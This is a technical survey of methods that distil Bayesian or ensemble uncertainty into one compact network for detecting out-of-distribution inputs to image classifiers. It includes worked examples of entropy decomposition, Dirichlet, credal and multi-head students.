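# Distilled Bayesian Uncertainty as a Detector of Out-of-Distribution Inputs

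## Point estimates, Bayesian averaging and distillation

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs to a deployed machine-learning model that do not come from its training distribution. It is needed because an ordinary classifier gives every input one of the labels it was trained on. A classifier trained on ten kinds of object gives one of those ten labels even to an X-ray or a photograph of a shop receipt, and nothing in the label shows that the image is unusual. People who deploy such a model therefore also want a number that rises when the input is unfamiliar, so that a person or a simpler system can take over.

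Bayesian statistics offers one way to measure uncertainty about an input. Many different networks fit the same training data about equally well, but their outputs can differ on inputs unlike that data, so the size of the difference can be used to flag such inputs. Running many networks on every input takes a lot of computation, so researchers have tried to train a single compact network to reproduce their outputs. The compact network needs little enough computation to deploy, but it is much less clear that it can still be used to flag unfamiliar inputs.

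### What softmax confidence measures

A classifier with $K$ classes computes a raw score, or logit, $z_k$ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Practitioners usually call the largest softmax probability the model's confidence. The softmax exponentiates the logits, so modest gaps between them become extreme probabilities. With two classes, a gap of 3 gives 95% and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found an average confidence of 91%.

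Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, explain such results with a sketch of a two-class problem. The training data occupy one interval of the input axis. Many functions fit the data inside that interval but diverge outside it. Ordinary training keeps only one of them, and if that function rises outside the interval, the softmax can assign a probability of 1 to a point far from the training data. Passing all the functions through the softmax and averaging the results would give a more moderate probability, because the high and low values would partly cancel.

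A network with one fixed set of weights is a point estimate. An output of (0.5, 0.5) means that the two labels are equally likely under those weights, but it doesn't reflect uncertainty about the weights themselves, because the calculation uses a single value for each. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) describes ordinary training as a very crude form of Bayesian inference that puts all the probability on a single point. This would do little harm if the data determined the weights closely. With millions of parameters and far fewer examples, they usually don't, and the different settings of the weights that fit the data represent different functions that agree on the training set.

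### Averaging over plausible networks

The Bayesian alternative starts from a prior $p(\theta)$ over the weights $\theta$ and updates it on the training data $D$. The result is the posterior, which gives high probability to weights that explain the labels well and that the prior did not rule out:

$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)$$

Bayesian model averaging then predicts with every setting of the weights at once, each counted according to its posterior probability. No one can compute that integral for a neural network, so in practice a finite set of $S$ sampled networks replaces it:

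$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\,p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, \theta_s)$$

Methods differ mainly in where the $\theta_s$ come from. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011, is according to *Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) the most commonly used sampler that works from small batches of data. It is ordinary gradient training with noise added. At step $t$ the algorithm draws a batch $B$ of $M$ examples out of $N$, moves the weights uphill on the estimated log posterior, and adds a Gaussian disturbance whose variance equals the step size $\eta_t$:

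$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\eta_t}{2}\Big(\nabla \log p(\theta_t) + \frac{N}{M}\sum_{i \in B}\nabla \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta_t)\Big) + z_t, \quad z_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \eta_t I)$$

The noise in SGLD keeps the weights from settling, so they move through the region of plausible networks while the experimenter periodically saves a copy. In *Bayesian Dark Knowledge*, Korattikara, Rathod and colleagues (2015) ran 100,000 steps on a toy problem, discarded the first 2,000 and kept every hundredth copy after that, which left about 1,000 networks. *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* (2026) explains that a fixed step size leaves the samples permanently biased relative to the true posterior, partly because the steps are discrete and partly because of batch noise, while a vanishing step size slows the movement of the weights. A student trained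 to imitate SGLD samples inherits any bias they have.

Monte Carlo dropout needs no new training if the network already uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training to limit overfitting. Gal and Ghahramani proved that training this way approximates inference in a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that puts a probability distribution over functions. The method leaves dropout on after training, runs the same input through the network $T$ times and treats the outputs as samples. They used 1,000 runs for their plots and judged that 10 already give a reasonable estimate. They also rotated an image of the digit 1 in steps and ran each of the 12 resulting images 100 times. The predicted label changed from 1 to 5 to 7. For the images around the change to 5, the output probabilities could spread over the whole range from 0 to 1 across runs, a sign of uncertainty that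 a single run would not show.

A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same architecture, each starting from different random weights. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) recommend five networks, train each on the full data set in a different random order, and average the predicted probabilities. In their experiments, giving each network its own resampled version of the data, a standard way to make ensemble members differ, hurt performance. To test the networks on unknown classes, they trained them on handwritten digits and then showed them images of letters. The entropy of the averaged prediction on letters rose much faster as they added networks than as they added dropout runs, and dropout still gave near-certain predictions on some letters.

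Researchers dispute whether a deep ensemble is Bayesian. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues call their method non-Bayesian. They also doubt the Bayesian reading of dropout, because a posterior must depend on the data and a dropout rate that nobody tuned on the data does not. Wilson and Izmailov reply that the aim is an accurate average prediction, which does not require faithful samples from the posterior. Averaging networks that compute nearly the same function adds nothing, but networks trained from separate random starts land in separate regions of good weights, so a few of them can cover more distinct functions than many samples from one region. On a small regression problem, Wilson and Izmailov compared 50 independently trained networks with a close approximation of the true answer, made by running 200 chains of a slow but accurate sampler. The ensemble tracked it well between clusters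 of data, where a standard variational method, which fits one simple distribution around a single region, was extremely overconfident. That is a toy case, but the argument explains why later work so often uses ensembles as teachers. Neither side promises safety on unfamiliar inputs, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues note that even exact Bayesian averaging carries no guarantee when the data shift.

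### Separating noise from ignorance

A set of networks gives more than an average. Let $p_1, \dots, p_M$ be the class probabilities that the $M$ members assign to an input, $\bar p$ their mean, and $H[p] = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$ the entropy, which is 0 for a certain prediction and largest for an even spread. Then

$$\underbrace{H[\bar p]}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m]}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

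The aleatoric term is the uncertainty in the members' individual predictions, for instance because two classes overlap. The remainder $I$ is the mutual information between the label and the weights. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when all members give the same probabilities. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) and *Generalized Bayesian Posterior Expectation Distillation for Deep Neural Networks* (Vadera, Jalain and Marlin, 2020) call the two parts data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty.

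Two inputs to a teacher with two members and two classes show what the formula separates (entropies in nats, the unit that goes with the natural logarithm):

| Input | Member 1 | Member 2 | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| B | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

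Input A might be a smudged digit halfway between a 1 and a 7. Every member gives the two digits similar probabilities, and more training data of the same kind would not help. On input B, each member puts nearly all its probability on one class, but the class differs between members, which is the pattern one hopes for on an unfamiliar input. The average prediction is the same for both inputs, so a detector that uses only the average must flag both or neither. If it flags both, A is a false alarm.

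Mutual information can also miss out-of-distribution inputs. Suppose both members output (0.99, 0.01) on an input from an unknown class. Total uncertainty is then 0.056 and epistemic uncertainty is zero, so neither score flags the input. Something similar happened in the experiment with letters, where the ensemble agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a handwritten 1. The formula does not itself make disagreement grow away from the training data, and Malinin and colleagues are accordingly careful to describe this growth as behaviour that a well-chosen prior should produce.

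### The cost of many networks

With $S$ stored samples, prediction takes $S$ times as long and $S$ times as much memory as with a point estimate. In their largest experiment, Korattikara and colleagues used a network of 500,000 parameters, small even for its time, and could store only one sample of it. Dropout stores only one set of weights but still needs $T$ runs per prediction. Gal and Ghahramani point out that these can run in parallel, which keeps the delay constant given enough hardware. A monitor has to score every input, so the extra computation recurs with each prediction.

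Distillation moves most of that computation to the training stage. The developers run the teacher on a collection of inputs, the transfer set, and train one student network to match the teacher's outputs. The transfer set needs no human labels because the teacher supplies the targets. After training, only the student runs.

What the student can learn depends on the target. In mean distillation the target is the averaged prediction, so inputs A and B above both have the target (0.5, 0.5), and the student can't learn to distinguish them. Malinin and colleagues object more generally that the average discards the diversity of the members, and that mutual information can't be recovered from it. Their alternative, distribution distillation, also trains the student on the spread of the members' predictions. Under either scheme the student has one fixed set of weights, so it is itself a point estimate,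 and its uncertainty output on inputs far from the transfer set is an extrapolation like any other network output.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that earlier papers had not formally defined OOD, and proposed a definition in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark suite for OOD detectors. Roughly, a distribution is OOD relative to the training distribution if almost all of its probability lies in regions where the training distribution has practically none. For example, a photograph of a car is OOD for an animal classifier.

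Real inputs can differ from training data in two ways, and *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) illustrates both with a driving system trained in sunny weather. Snow changes how the road looks, but a car in the snow is still a car, and the classifier should label it as one. This change in appearance is called covariate shift. A deer belongs to a class that was absent from training, so the system should reject it. The appearance of new classes is called semantic shift, and benchmarks for OOD detection mostly test for this kind. In the scheme of Zhang and colleagues, a blurry dog counts as in-distribution for a classifier trained to recognize dogs, so flagging it as OOD is an error.

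An operator may want an alarm even when only the appearance of the inputs has changed. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a vision system at night, where accuracy can be expected to drop even if every category is familiar. A benchmark score for detecting new classes therefore covers only part of what the operator wants to know.

Researchers also grade OOD inputs by how closely they resemble the training data. The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), defined near OOD data as containing only new classes, and far OOD data as combining new classes with an obvious change of appearance. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues count photographs of other objects from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near OOD, and sets of digits, textures and scenes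 as far OOD. ImageNet has 1,000 varied classes, so they could not separate near from far by meaning. Instead, they classed the data sets that detectors find hard as near and the easy ones as far. Low scores on near OOD data for ImageNet therefore partly follow from the definition.

High scores on far OOD data also deserve some suspicion. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that existing detectors rely heavily on appearance. They do well when the OOD data look very different, but degrade when the test also includes known classes in an altered style. A simple probabilistic model of low-level image statistics identified samples with changed appearance almost perfectly. A detector can therefore separate digits from photographs without having learned anything about which classes are new.

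### Scoring a detector

A detector computes a score for each input, such as the entropy of the averaged prediction or the mutual information, and flags the input as OOD when the score passes a threshold. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the fraction of OOD inputs flagged against the fraction of in-distribution inputs flagged as the threshold varies. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution input. For example, suppose three in-distribution inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two OOD inputs score 0.5 and 0.7. The OOD input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. A detector that guesses at random gets 50% on average.

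AUROC depends only on how a score ranks the inputs, so it can be high even when a classifier is confident on unfamiliar ones. The digit classifier that was 91% confident on noise still reached an AUROC of 90%, because it was even more confident on real digits. The same score, the largest softmax probability, did far worse when the unfamiliar inputs resembled the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a part-of-speech tagger on newspaper text and found that the AUROC was 80% for detecting tweets but 61% for detecting weblogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's.

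Using distilled uncertainty to detect OOD inputs requires evidence on three points. The first is whether the teachers themselves flag OOD inputs better than a single network does, which is less settled than the theory suggests. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) collected published AUROC figures. In one comparison on many data sets, softmax confidence scored 72.6%, Monte Carlo dropout 73.5% and an ensemble 72.8%. In another, with CIFAR-10 against photographs of house numbers, an ensemble raised the figure from 90.6% to 93.3%. The second point is whether the student keeps the teacher's signal on inputs that neither the training data nor the transfer set covered, which good accuracy on familiar inputs does not establish. The third is whether the signal is good enough to run a monitor with one fixed threshold in a stream where OOD inputs may be rare. AUROC is not enough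 to show this because it does not account for the choice of threshold or the rarity of OOD inputs.

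## How one network is trained to carry the uncertainty of many

What a monitor can read from a student depends mainly on the training target, and the simplest target is the teacher's average prediction.

### Distilling the average

Korattikara and colleagues called their method Bayesian Dark Knowledge, after Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's term for the information that sits inside a teacher network and that distillation can pass on. Their teacher is the sequence of networks $\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$ that SGLD produces. The student has its own weights $w$ and outputs class probabilities $q(y \mid x, w)$. Training brings $q$ close to the teacher's averaged prediction as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions coincide and grows as they separate. Up to a constant, that means minimising a cross-entropy, averaged over the $S$ teacher samples and over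 the inputs $x'$ of the transfer set $D'$:

$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{1}{|D'|}\sum_{x' \in D'}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(y=k \mid x', \theta_s)\,\ln q(y=k \mid x', w)$$

The teacher's probabilities enter this loss linearly, so one sampled network gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient, and the algorithm never needs all the sampled networks at once. Each iteration draws a batch of labelled training data and moves the teacher by one SGLD step. It then draws a batch of transfer inputs, runs the updated teacher on them, and takes one ordinary gradient step to bring the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. The next iteration overwrites the teacher. For handwritten digits, Korattikara and colleagues ran a million such iterations while holding only two networks in memory.

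The choice of transfer inputs controls where the student will be accurate. On a toy problem with two input dimensions, Korattikara and colleagues drew points uniformly from a square that included regions far from the 20 training points. Uniform sampling can't cover the 784 pixel dimensions of a digit image, so for the digits they took training images and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. They had divided the pixel values by 126, so the noise is roughly an eighth of the gap between neighbouring grey levels. The student gets fresh inputs at every step, but for practical purposes they are all training images, and none shows how the teacher responds to a letter or a photograph.

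On input A, both members of the two-member teacher output (0.5, 0.5). On input B, one outputs (0.99, 0.01) and the other (0.01, 0.99). If the student outputs $(q_1, q_2)$, its loss on A, averaged over the members, is $-0.5\ln q_1 - 0.5\ln q_2$. Its loss on B is half of $(-0.99\ln q_1 - 0.01\ln q_2)$ plus half of $(-0.01\ln q_1 - 0.99\ln q_2)$, which is also $-0.5\ln q_1 - 0.5\ln q_2$. The two losses are therefore the same function of the student's output, and both are lowest at (0.5, 0.5).

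Once the student outputs (0.5, 0.5), a training step on A does not change it, while a step on B pushes the first logit up or down with a gradient of size 0.49, depending on which member is used in that step. These pushes cancel over time and leave no trace in the finished student. A monitor can compute only total uncertainty from the student, which is 0.693 for both inputs.

### Adding an output for expected entropy

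Vadera and colleagues generalised the procedure to other averages over the posterior. They choose a function $g(y, x, \theta)$ and train the student to output its posterior average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta \mid D)}\big[g(y, x, \theta)\big]$$

If $g$ is the class probability $p(y \mid x, \theta)$, this is the usual averaged prediction and the method reduces to Bayesian Dark Knowledge. If $g$ is the entropy of the sampled network's prediction, the average is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty. For out-of-distribution detection, Vadera and colleagues trained one student to output both the $K$ class probabilities $q$ and the expected entropy $h$. The epistemic uncertainty is then $H[q] - h$. A and B still have the same class probabilities, but the target for $h$ is 0.693 on A and 0.056 on B. A student that perfectly fits these targets reproduces the teacher's epistemic values of 0 and 0.637.

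The extra output is harder to train online. Vadera and colleagues use the absolute error between $h$ and its target, which is not linear in the target, so training the student on one sampled network at a time is no longer enough. Suppose nine of ten teacher networks are nearly certain about an input, each with an entropy of 0.01, and the tenth has an entropy of 0.60. The average is 0.069, but a student trained on the ten values one by one with an absolute-error loss settles at their median, 0.01, and the tenth network's uncertainty is lost.

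They therefore define two estimators of the target. The first, $U_s$, uses only the value from the current teacher network. The second, $U_o$, keeps a running average for each transfer input $x_i$, where $m_i$ counts how often that input has come up so far:

$$\hat g_i \;\leftarrow\; \frac{m_i\,\hat g_i + g(x_i, \theta_t)}{m_i + 1}$$

The running average has less variance, but the algorithm must store one number per transfer input for the entropy and $K$ per input for the class probabilities. Using a running average also rules out an endless supply of freshly perturbed images, because an average can only build up if the same input recurs. Vadera and colleagues always used $U_o$ for the entropy in their out-of-distribution tests. For the class probabilities, they mostly reported results with $U_s$, whose noise averages out under the cross-entropy loss.

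The algorithm also updates the student less often than it draws SGLD samples, because successive samples resemble each other. It discards the samples from an initial period (1,000 steps for digits, 10,000 for CIFAR-10) and then trains the student only at regular intervals. The resulting teacher consists of about 100,000 networks, which would be impractical to store.

The student learns $q$ and $h$ from separate losses, so $h$ can exceed $H[q]$. The teacher's mutual information can't be negative, but on input A, overestimating $h$ by 0.01 makes the student's value −0.01. On any ambiguous but familiar input, the student gets its small epistemic value by subtracting one large estimate from another, each with its own error.

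Student size also matters, because the average of many networks is a more complicated function than any one of them. In Bayesian Dark Knowledge, the student for the digits had the same architecture as a single teacher sample. Vadera and colleagues tried two ways of finding a better architecture. In the first, they compared students made by widening the teacher's layers by every combination of various factors, a search that grows exponentially with the number of layers. In the second, they started from a large student and added a penalty on the size of each unit's group of incoming weights, which drives whole groups to zero. They could then delete those units and fine-tune what remained.

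### Predicting a Dirichlet distribution

A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over probability vectors. For $K$ classes it has positive parameters $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$ with sum $\alpha_0$, and its density at the vector $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{Dir}(\pi; \alpha) = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha_0)}{\prod_{c}\Gamma(\alpha_c)}\prod_{c=1}^{K}\pi_c^{\alpha_c - 1}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, the extension of the factorial to non-integers. The ratios $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$ give the average vector and $\alpha_0$ sets how tightly the distribution gathers around it. With two classes, Dir(50, 50) stays close to (0.5, 0.5) and Dir(1, 1) is uniform over all possible vectors. With parameters below 1, the density piles up at the corners, where one class has nearly all the probability.

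In ensemble distribution distillation, Malinin and colleagues train the student to output such a distribution. The network is an ordinary classifier with $K$ logits $z_c$, and they set $\alpha_c = e^{z_c}$. The average vector is then the softmax of the logits, so the student classifies in the usual way. The additional information is in the overall level of the logits. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but multiplies $\alpha_0$, which makes the distribution tighter or looser.

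For $N$ transfer inputs and $M$ members, where member $m$ assigns the probabilities $\pi^{(im)}$ to input $i$, the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the members' predictions under the student's Dirichlet:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ln\Gamma(\alpha_0^{(i)}) - \sum_{c}\ln\Gamma(\alpha_c^{(i)}) + \sum_{c}(\alpha_c^{(i)} - 1)\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\ln\pi_c^{(im)}\Big]$$

The members appear only in the last term, through the mean of $\ln\pi_c$, so for each input the student receives only $K$ numbers from them, the mean log-probabilities. Mean distillation also passes on $K$ numbers, the mean probabilities, but the mean log-probabilities are much more sensitive to a member that gives a class a probability near zero. On A both mean log-probabilities are −0.693, and on B both are −2.308, so the student can learn to separate the two inputs. Since the loss is again an average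 over members, it also works online, and Vadera and colleagues used it that way to train a Dirichlet student on their stream of 100,000 networks.

After training, one run of the student gives all the uncertainty measures in closed form. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the average vector. The expected entropy is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[H[\pi]\big] = -\sum_{c=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}\big(\psi(\alpha_c + 1) - \psi(\alpha_0 + 1)\big)$$

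where $\psi$, the digamma function, is the derivative of $\ln\Gamma$. Mutual information is the difference between the two. For Dir(50, 50) the bracket is $\psi(51) - \psi(101)$, which equals minus the sum of $1/51, 1/52, \dots, 1/100$, or −0.688. The mutual information is then 0.693 − 0.688 = 0.005. For Dir(1, 1) the bracket is $\psi(2) - \psi(3) = -1/2$, and the mutual information is 0.193.

| Student output | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
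|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dir(50, 50) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.688 | 0.005 |
| Dir(1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| Dir(0.244, 0.244) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.260 | 0.433 |

The last row is the Dirichlet that maximises the likelihood of the two members on input B. Its epistemic uncertainty is 0.433, compared with the teacher's 0.637, so even a perfectly trained student counts about a third of the disagreement as noise. This happens because the two members sit near opposite corners of the simplex, and a Dirichlet that covers both corners also puts density between them. On input A the members agree exactly, so the likelihood has no maximum and keeps rising as the parameters grow. Real members never agree exactly, but they can come close on training images.

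Malinin and colleagues concede that a Dirichlet may be too simple, since the members' predictions might form several clusters or a crescent. They suggest mixtures of Dirichlets or a logistic-normal distribution as possible replacements. They add that maximum likelihood penalizes a student heavily for giving almost no density to a member's prediction but only mildly for covering predictions that no member made, so the fitted distribution tends to be wider than the spread of the ensemble's predictions.

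Training is also hard to start. The members are nearly certain on training images, so their predictions sit in the corners of the space of probability vectors, while a freshly initialised student has its density near the centre. The two barely overlap, and the optimisation gets stuck. Malinin and colleagues therefore divide the members' logits by a temperature $T$ greater than 1 and set the student's parameters to $e^{z_c/T}$. This moves the targets towards the centre and spreads out the student's distribution. At $T = 10$, a member's output of (0.99, 0.01) becomes (0.61, 0.39). The two members on input B then look almost alike, so the temperature must come down during training for the student to learn how far apart they really are.

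The schedule for CIFAR-10 kept the temperature at 10 for 30 epochs (passes through the data), lowered it linearly to 1 over the next 30, and left it there for the last 30. Malinin and colleagues chose 10 over 5 and 20 and did not test other schedules extensively, but they report that temperature scaling was necessary for all three of their image data sets. Mean distillation did best at a fixed temperature of 2.5, and annealing made its accuracy worse. Malinin and colleagues also mix each member's prediction with a uniform distribution, which gets a weight of 0.0001, because the logarithm is undefined if a computer rounds a probability to zero.

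Log-probabilities cause more trouble when there are many classes. A class with a probability of 0.9 has a log-probability of −0.1, but one with a probability of one in a million has −13.8, so a few very unlikely classes can outweigh the plausible ones. Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021), in *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, show that under the Dirichlet likelihood low-probability classes produce larger gradients than high-probability ones, so training concentrates on the unlikely classes. They first fit a "proxy" Dirichlet to the ensemble, then minimise the reverse KL divergence from the student to the proxy, which penalises the student for placing density where the proxy has little. They tested this with 1,000 image classes and with a translation model with 40,000 output classes.

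### Predicting an interval for each class

The Dirichlet student needs a target that no data set provides, because nobody has ground-truth Dirichlet labels. Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification*, avoid the assumption about shape. For each class $k$ they take the lowest and highest probability that any member assigns:

$$\underline{p}_k = \min_m p_{m,k}, \qquad \overline{p}_k = \max_m p_{m,k}, \qquad \Delta_k = \overline{p}_k - \underline{p}_k$$

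The credal set consists of all probability vectors whose entries lie within these intervals. To classify an input they still need a single vector, which they call the intersection probability. It lies the same fraction $\beta$ of the way up every interval, with $\beta$ set so that the entries sum to 1:

$$p^*_k = \underline{p}_k + \beta\,\Delta_k, \qquad \beta = \frac{1 - \sum_k \underline{p}_k}{\sum_k \Delta_k}$$

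On input B, both classes have the interval from 0.01 to 0.99. Each interval has width 0.98, so $\beta$ is 0.98/1.96 = 0.5 and the intersection probability is (0.5, 0.5). On input A, both intervals shrink to the single point 0.5, and the formula for $\beta$ becomes zero divided by zero. This happens only when the members agree exactly. When they nearly agree, the choice of $\beta$ barely affects the prediction.

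The student's last layer has $2K + 1$ outputs where an ordinary classifier has $K$. A softmax turns the first $K$ into the intersection probability $q^*$. A sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, turns the others into $K$ widths $d_k$ and one fraction $b$. The loss on each transfer input has three parts:

$$-\sum_{k} p^*_k \ln q^*_k \;+\; \sum_{k}(\Delta_k - d_k)^2 \;+\; (\beta - b)^2$$

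The cross-entropy trains the class prediction, and the two squared errors train the size and position of the intervals. At test time, the lower bound for class $k$ is $q^*_k - b\,d_k$ and the upper bound is $q^*_k + (1 - b)\,d_k$. Because the student predicts these quantities separately, a bound can fall below 0 or above 1, in which case Wang and colleagues clip it.

A numerical solver searches the credal set for the vectors with the highest and lowest entropy. The highest entropy serves as total uncertainty, the lowest as aleatoric uncertainty, and the difference between them as epistemic uncertainty. On B the highest entropy is 0.693, at (0.5, 0.5), and the lowest is 0.056, at either end of the set, so epistemic uncertainty is 0.637. On A it is zero. Both values equal the mutual information, but on B only because the two members are mirror images of each other, so their average is also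 the vector with the highest entropy in the set.

When the members split unevenly, the measures diverge. If nine of ten members output (0.99, 0.01) and one outputs (0.01, 0.99), the averaged prediction is (0.892, 0.108), which fairly clearly favors the first class, and the mutual information drops to 0.286. The intervals are the same as for input B, so the epistemic value is again 0.637 and the intersection probability is again a tie. The credal target reflects how far apart the most extreme members are but not how many members are on each side. One outlying member can therefore raise an alarm, which may be desirable in a monitor, but it can also make a correct classification ambiguous. Adding members to the teacher can only widen an interval or leave it unchanged.

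Wang and colleagues found that the student took 2.26 seconds to process the CIFAR-10 test set, while each of the five ensemble members took 2.22 seconds. They describe the overhead of the entropy search as marginal for up to ten classes. They are less sure about 100 or 1,000 classes, where most probabilities are close to zero and the squared-error terms may become unstable.

### Generating the teacher inside the student

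All these students require training or sampling a teacher. *Self-Distribution Distillation* (Fathullah and Gales, 2022) does without a separate teacher. Its network computes features for an input and passes them several times through its final linear layer, each time multiplying them by random noise with a mean of 1. The noisy passes act as ensemble members and are trained on the true labels with the usual cross-entropy. A further pass through the same layer, without noise, gives the logits of a Dirichlet student. Training smooths the noisy predictions with a temperature and fits a proxy Dirichlet to them by maximum likelihood. A KL loss, added to the cross-entropy with a small weight, pulls the student's Dirichlet towards this proxy.

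The method needs no more parameters than a standard classifier, and the only extra computation in training is the repeated pass through one layer. Because teacher and student share their weights, the student's average prediction starts out near the noisy ones, which eases the starting problem of Dirichlet training. But the teacher is weaker because its members share every feature. Their disagreement reflects the noise that the designers added more than different ways of fitting the data, which Wilson and Izmailov sought by training networks from separate random starts. Developers with more computing power can use a second method by Fathullah and Gales, which trains several such networks as an ensemble and then distils that ensemble.

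### Keeping the members apart

The most direct way to preserve disagreement is to imitate each member separately. *Hydra* (Tran, Veeling and colleagues, 2020) builds a student with one shared body and $M$ small output branches, or heads, one for each member of the teacher. Head $m$ learns to match member $m$, and the loss is the average of the $M$ KL divergences. On input B, one head learns (0.99, 0.01) and the other (0.01, 0.99), and mutual information can then be computed from the heads with the usual formula. The method requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

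In the first phase of training, the student learns the teacher's average with a single head. In the second, Tran and colleagues copy that head $M - 1$ times and train each head to match a different member of the ensemble. Without the first phase, the student sometimes failed to converge. The heads start out identical, so all their diversity has to develop in the second phase, and they need enough capacity for it. For CIFAR-10, the teacher had 50 members, each a small residual network with nine blocks of layers. The student has a shared body of eight blocks and one more block for each head, so it runs 58 blocks per input, compared with 9 for a single network and 450 for the ensemble. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) cautions that separate output heads may not be enough to copy every member in detail, and that splitting the network earlier takes more computation.

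*Simple Regularisation for Uncertainty-Aware Knowledge Distillation* (2022) criticizes Hydra's multi-step training and its limits on the student's architecture. It proposes Hydra+, which trains in one step with a modified loss that includes a term to encourage diversity among the heads.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*, keep the shared body but replace the fixed heads by random ones. For a teacher with a single numerical output, they write member $i$ as

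$$f_i(x) = \mu(x) + \Phi(x)^{\top} z_i, \qquad z_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The student network outputs the mean $\mu(x)$ and a vector $\Phi(x)$ of $q$ factor loadings, and the $q$ numbers in $z_i$ identify the member. For classification, the same construction produces the logits. Park and colleagues train the student by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the $z_i$ under the current student and improving the student under those estimates. Because this can converge to a poor solution, they first pretrain the student with a penalty that keeps the estimated $z_i$ close to a normal distribution. Hydra in effect fits $z_i$ as a fixed set of head weights for each member, which they consider prone to bias.

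At prediction time the network runs once, and simulating each new member takes only a random draw of $z$ and a multiplication. The same draw of $z$ applies to every input, so a simulated member gives related answers on related inputs. A Dirichlet student treats each input separately, so it does not model these relations.

*Functional Ensemble Distillation* (2022) trains a generator to imitate individual ensemble members. The generator takes an input and a random noise vector and returns one prediction. Using the same noise vector across a whole batch gives the predictions of one simulated member. The training loss is the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of samples, which here are the real and simulated members' predictions on the batch. If the noise is too weak, the generator gives nearly the same prediction for an input every time. Prediction is much faster than with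 the full ensemble but noticeably slower than with a single network.

Wang, Vicol and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Distillation of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, retain the most information about the posterior because they generate network weights. They train a generative adversarial network on the weights that SGLD visits, so that a generator learns to produce samples that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. This removes the need to store the samples, and in principle any property of the posterior can still be estimated. But as Vadera and colleagues point out, a user still has to generate many networks and average their outputs for every prediction, which is the computation distillation was supposed to remove.

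### Predicting a number

When the output is a number, mean distillation loses less. In the regression version of Bayesian Dark Knowledge, each teacher network predicts a value $f(x \mid \theta)$, and all of them share one noise variance $1/\lambda_n$. The student outputs a mean $\mu$ and a log-variance $a$, and for each sampled teacher network the loss is

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big[a + e^{-a}\Big(\big(f(x \mid \theta_s) - \mu\big)^2 + \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big)\Big]$$

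Averaged over the samples, this loss is smallest when $\mu$ is the mean of the teacher's predictions and $e^{a}$ is their variance plus $1/\lambda_n$. Since the noise is the same everywhere, subtracting it leaves the variance of the members' predictions, which is the epistemic part. Subtraction fails when the noise varies between inputs, because the student learns only the total variance. For example, two members that predict 0 and 10 with a noise variance of 1 give a student with mean 5 and variance 26, and so do two members that both predict 5 with a noise variance of 26.

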